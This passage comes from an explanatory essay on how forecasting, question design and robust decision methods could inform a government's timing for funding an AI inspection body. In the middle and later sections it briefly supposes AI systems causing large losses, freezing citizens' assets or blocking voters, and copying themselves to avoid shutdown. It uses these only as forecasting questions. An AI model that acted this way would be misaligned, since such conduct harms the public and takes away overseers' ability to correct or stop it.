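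The rule is still worth running alongside human forecasts to check whether people improve on it. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compared Foretell's crowd with trend extrapolation on 16 quantities, expressing each error as a fraction of the width of the trend's 95% range. The average error was 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.56 for the trend. The crowd was clearly better on eight quantities, the trend was clearly better on three, and five were ties.

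For trade between the United States and China in 2020, extrapolating the trend gave $635 billion and the crowd forecast $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd foresaw the drop but overestimated it. CSET cautions that the sample was small and that some forecasters could have seen data from the period they were forecasting. The crowd may also have had an unusual advantage, since the pandemic disrupted many trends in 2020.

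Some of the government's questions are about dates, such as when ten companies will be training models that the law covers. Forecasters who answer 2033 might still see a 40% chance of this happening before 2031, which a single year would not show. The government should ask one group for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and another group for the chance by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035. In the survey of AI researchers, answers to those two formats were 17 years apart, so a large gap between the groups would be a reason not to rely on either.

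### Writing the resolution rules

The main question might resolve yes if an incident that begins in 2029 or 2030 causes at least $10 billion in direct losses (in 2026 prices) within 12 months, and an AI system chose and carried out steps that led to the losses, whoever instructed it. Three people chosen in advance, with no ties to the inspection body or an AI company, would decide by the end of 2032. If published estimates of the losses differ, they would use the median.

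Everything after the $10 billion clarifies the question without making it much more specific, except the clause about the AI system's part in the loss. An inquiry might blame both an AI agent and a careless administrator, so requiring the inquiry to call AI the main cause would exclude many cases that worry the government.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a useful example of how to turn a broad fear into a question with clear criteria. Its question on "administrative disempowerment" resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The numbers make the question clear, and it stays broad because any one item is enough. Metaculus's question on general AI,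 by contrast, requires all of its conditions to be met.

A question with a clear rule for settling it can still mislead. McCaslin and colleagues also asked whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. They expected a yes to be bad news, but superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk fell by about a fifth on average if the answer was yes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that forecasters were picturing a world with no highly capable AI at all. The government could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether a highly capable system exists.

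Writing and judging many such questions takes a lot of work, and AI can now do some of it. Earlier automated systems mostly used regular data such as weather and share prices, but Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 varied questions about real events and resolve them several months later. People should still check the answers that affect the decision most.

### Clusters of near-term questions

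The government can't wait until 2032 to learn whether its forecasters were right. Tetlock proposes asking experts what we should expect to see soon if a distant scenario is on its way, a method he calls "Bayesian question clustering". For one scenario, widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, experts proposed early signs and gave each a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the sign if the scenario is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. They gave a ratio of 2.5 to a robot completing an army land-navigation course untethered by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020.

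The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Seeing a sign multiplies the odds by that sign's likelihood ratio. A forecaster who gives the scenario 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If the robot completes the course, the odds become 2.5 to 9, which is a probability of 22%. If the aircraft also wins, the odds become 5 to 9, or 36%.

The second step assumes that the two signs are independent apart from their link to the scenario. But both depend on progress in the same technologies, so seeing one makes the other more likely. If the second sign's ratio falls to 1.2 once the first has appeared, the scenario's probability reaches only 25%.

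A ratio alone doesn't show how useful a question is. A sign with a ratio of 2.5 could have a 50% chance of appearing if the scenario is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, or 5% and 2%. In the first case, not seeing the sign lowers the forecaster's probability for the scenario from 10% to 6.5%, so she learns something either way. In the second, she will almost certainly not see the sign, which lowers her probability only to 9.7%.

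Page and colleagues describe a simplified version of Tetlock's idea, without likelihood ratios. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, combining rising or falling tension between the United States and China with a growing or shrinking AI industry. They broke each scenario into near-term trends and looked for quantities that the crowd expected to depart from their past course. For example, the crowd forecast that trade between the two countries in 2021 would be $142 billion below the trend, or 0.9 times the width of the trend's range. The four departures for US–China tension averaged 0.6 on this scale, or 0.8 with more weight on trade.

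The early results favoured the two scenarios in which tension rose, partly because the crowd expected the Pentagon's spending on AI to exceed its trend. CSET later reported that this spending had fallen below the trend. Correcting the error weakened the case for both scenarios, so it didn't help choose between them, but it removed some of the evidence against the third.

The likelihood ratios are the least tested part of Tetlock's method. Tetlock thinks experts are good at generating questions but isn't sure they are good at answering them, and estimating a likelihood ratio is a way of answering one. His question clusters at least give forecasters feedback within a few years.

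### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether experts could find better indicators than the questions people already discuss. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the answers to build "conditional trees", diagrams whose branches show possible events and how much each would raise or lower that chance. They turned the events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged a selection of them.

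A question's value here is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove, on average. A question whose answer settled the matter would score 100%. The average question resolving by 2030 scored nine times as high as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, but the scores were low. The best 2030 question, on administrative disempowerment, scored 3.6% among the superforecasters, while the best of the popular questions scored under 0.3%.

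That 3.6% came largely from one person. She gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but it would raise her estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That event accounted for half of her total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). Three of the other seven people wouldn't have changed their estimates.

The experts gave extinction by 2100 an average probability of 17%. Questions resolving by 2030 removed only 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070. The superforecasters' averages were 1.2% and 1.5%. If the experts are right, we will learn little by 2030 about the risk of extinction by 2100, however well we write the questions.

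Answers to such unfamiliar questions are also unstable. The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25% in July 2023 and 0.94% in a follow-up in early 2024, because two people quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. On average, that rise was larger than the effect the superforecasters expected from most of the indicators.

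### When to ask again

Weaker indicators are enough for the inspection decision than for a forecast of extinction, because the 13% chance of a $10 billion incident in 2029 or 2030 is already close to the 10% threshold for acting. Suppose the government asks whether any AI incident will cause at least $100 million of damage in the first half of 2027. Its advisers think the chance of a yes is 60% if the $10 billion incident is coming and 30% if it isn't, which makes the overall chance 34%. A yes would raise the 13% to 23%, and a no would lower it to 8%, so the government would act only after a yes.

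Whether to wait for the answer depends on what the delay costs. Funding the body now has an expected gain of $60 million over waiting until 2029 (13% × $2 billion, less $200 million). If the government decides in mid-2027, it saves six months of spending but loses a quarter of the extra inspections. A yes would then be worth $195 million, and with a 34% chance of a yes, the expected gain is $66 million. If the same answer came at the end of 2027, the expected gain would be only $44 million.

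So waiting six months is about as good as acting now, and waiting a year is worse. The government should ask its questions again in June 2027, shortly before it has to decide, and then every six months with the wording unchanged. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, recommends tying these reviews to the policy planning cycle and re-examining the scenarios when a question resolves unexpectedly.

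### Worried and sceptical forecasters

Near-term questions can also show whether people who disagree about a distant risk will ever have reason to agree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

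The distant question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

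The institute also describes what a fairly informative question looks like for each side, using illustrative numbers.

| | Before | If the event happens (20% chance) | If it doesn't (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Each person's two possible estimates must average out to the one she started with, because if she already expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should have raised it before. The event probably won't happen, so the usual result is the small change in the last column. The two rows describe different questions because the two sides rarely found the same evidence persuasive. The worried group cared most about whether researchers learn to make AI systems do what people want, while the sceptics cared most about deadly new technologies and AI systems seeking power.

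The groups largely agreed about AI's progress. The worried group gave a median 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Even a very accurate forecast of AI capabilities would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

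The blog post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people who disagree often divide the world into different parts, so a shared list of conditional questions can miss what matters to each of them. The institute's participants gave this some support. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that have died out since humans arrived. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, possibly because they saw such a change as a sign of new evidence.

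### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe when making policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or her own judgment. Human extinction from AI has no similar past events, and there is no theory for predicting it as there is for asteroid impacts. That leaves judgment, which differed between groups in the 2022 tournament. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people they affect, and that forecasters' opinions aren't enough to do so.

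A good record doesn't help either, in their view, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overstate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two answered different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably identify the better one with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

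This overstates the difficulty. Roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under either score if both forecasters answered the same ones and all had true probabilities below 1%. That is a lot, but a tournament with AI-written questions could manage it. It couldn't show that skill on ordinary rare events carries over to AI catastrophe, though, and this is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Some advocates of forecasting share the concern. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as badly suited to extreme risks because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. The newsletter Predictions compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls and would use them only as background for short-range ones.

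One reply is that a decision still depends on probabilities even when nobody states them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but people rarely state their starting beliefs. If the invented government waits until 2029, it is acting as if the risk in 2029 and 2030 is below 10%, or as if inspections would do less good than its advisers think. A product manager at Metaculus says in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities also let us see who has been accurate about AI progress.

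This reply is right about decisions, but a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, and doesn't make a precise estimate trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, and the first half of the inspection example needs little more than such forecasts.

They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". In a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

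Planning under deep uncertainty develops that idea more systematically. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable. Analysts using this approach test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in all of them. Popper later applied the approach to national security in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022).

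For the inspection body, this suggests looking for a third option. Suppose the government could spend $20 million a year in 2027 and 2028 on a small team to hire key staff and draft the law. The full body could then begin inspections in 2030, which would cover about half of the risk in the two years. The table shows the expected gain over waiting, in millions of dollars, for four possible values of the risk.

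| Option | 1% risk | 7% risk | 13% risk | 29% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until 2029 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small team now | −30 | 30 | 90 | 250 |
| Full body now | −180 | −60 | 60 | 380 |

The small team falls at most $130 million short of the best option, which happens when the risk is 29%. Waiting can fall $380 million short, and the full body $180 million. A planner who wants to limit the largest possible regret would choose the small team, without having to decide which column is most likely.

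Someone still had to decide which columns to include in the table. If it had a column for a risk above 34%, the small team's worst shortfall would exceed the full body's, and the planner would fund the full body. Leaving out that column amounts to a rough judgment that so high a risk is too improbable to consider. Page and colleagues also note that hedging has a downside, so policy should target a scenario more as it becomes more probable.

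Scenarios and probabilities therefore work better together, as Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose in *A Better Crystal Ball*. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, available by June 2026, covers how intelligence analysts could fit forecasting into scenario planning and other methods they already use.

The invented government needs to know whether the risk is below 4%, where waiting is best, above 16%, where the full body is best, or in between, but not whether it is 12% or 13%. On the present figures, it would start the small team in 2027 and expand it if the June forecasts put the risk clearly above 16%.
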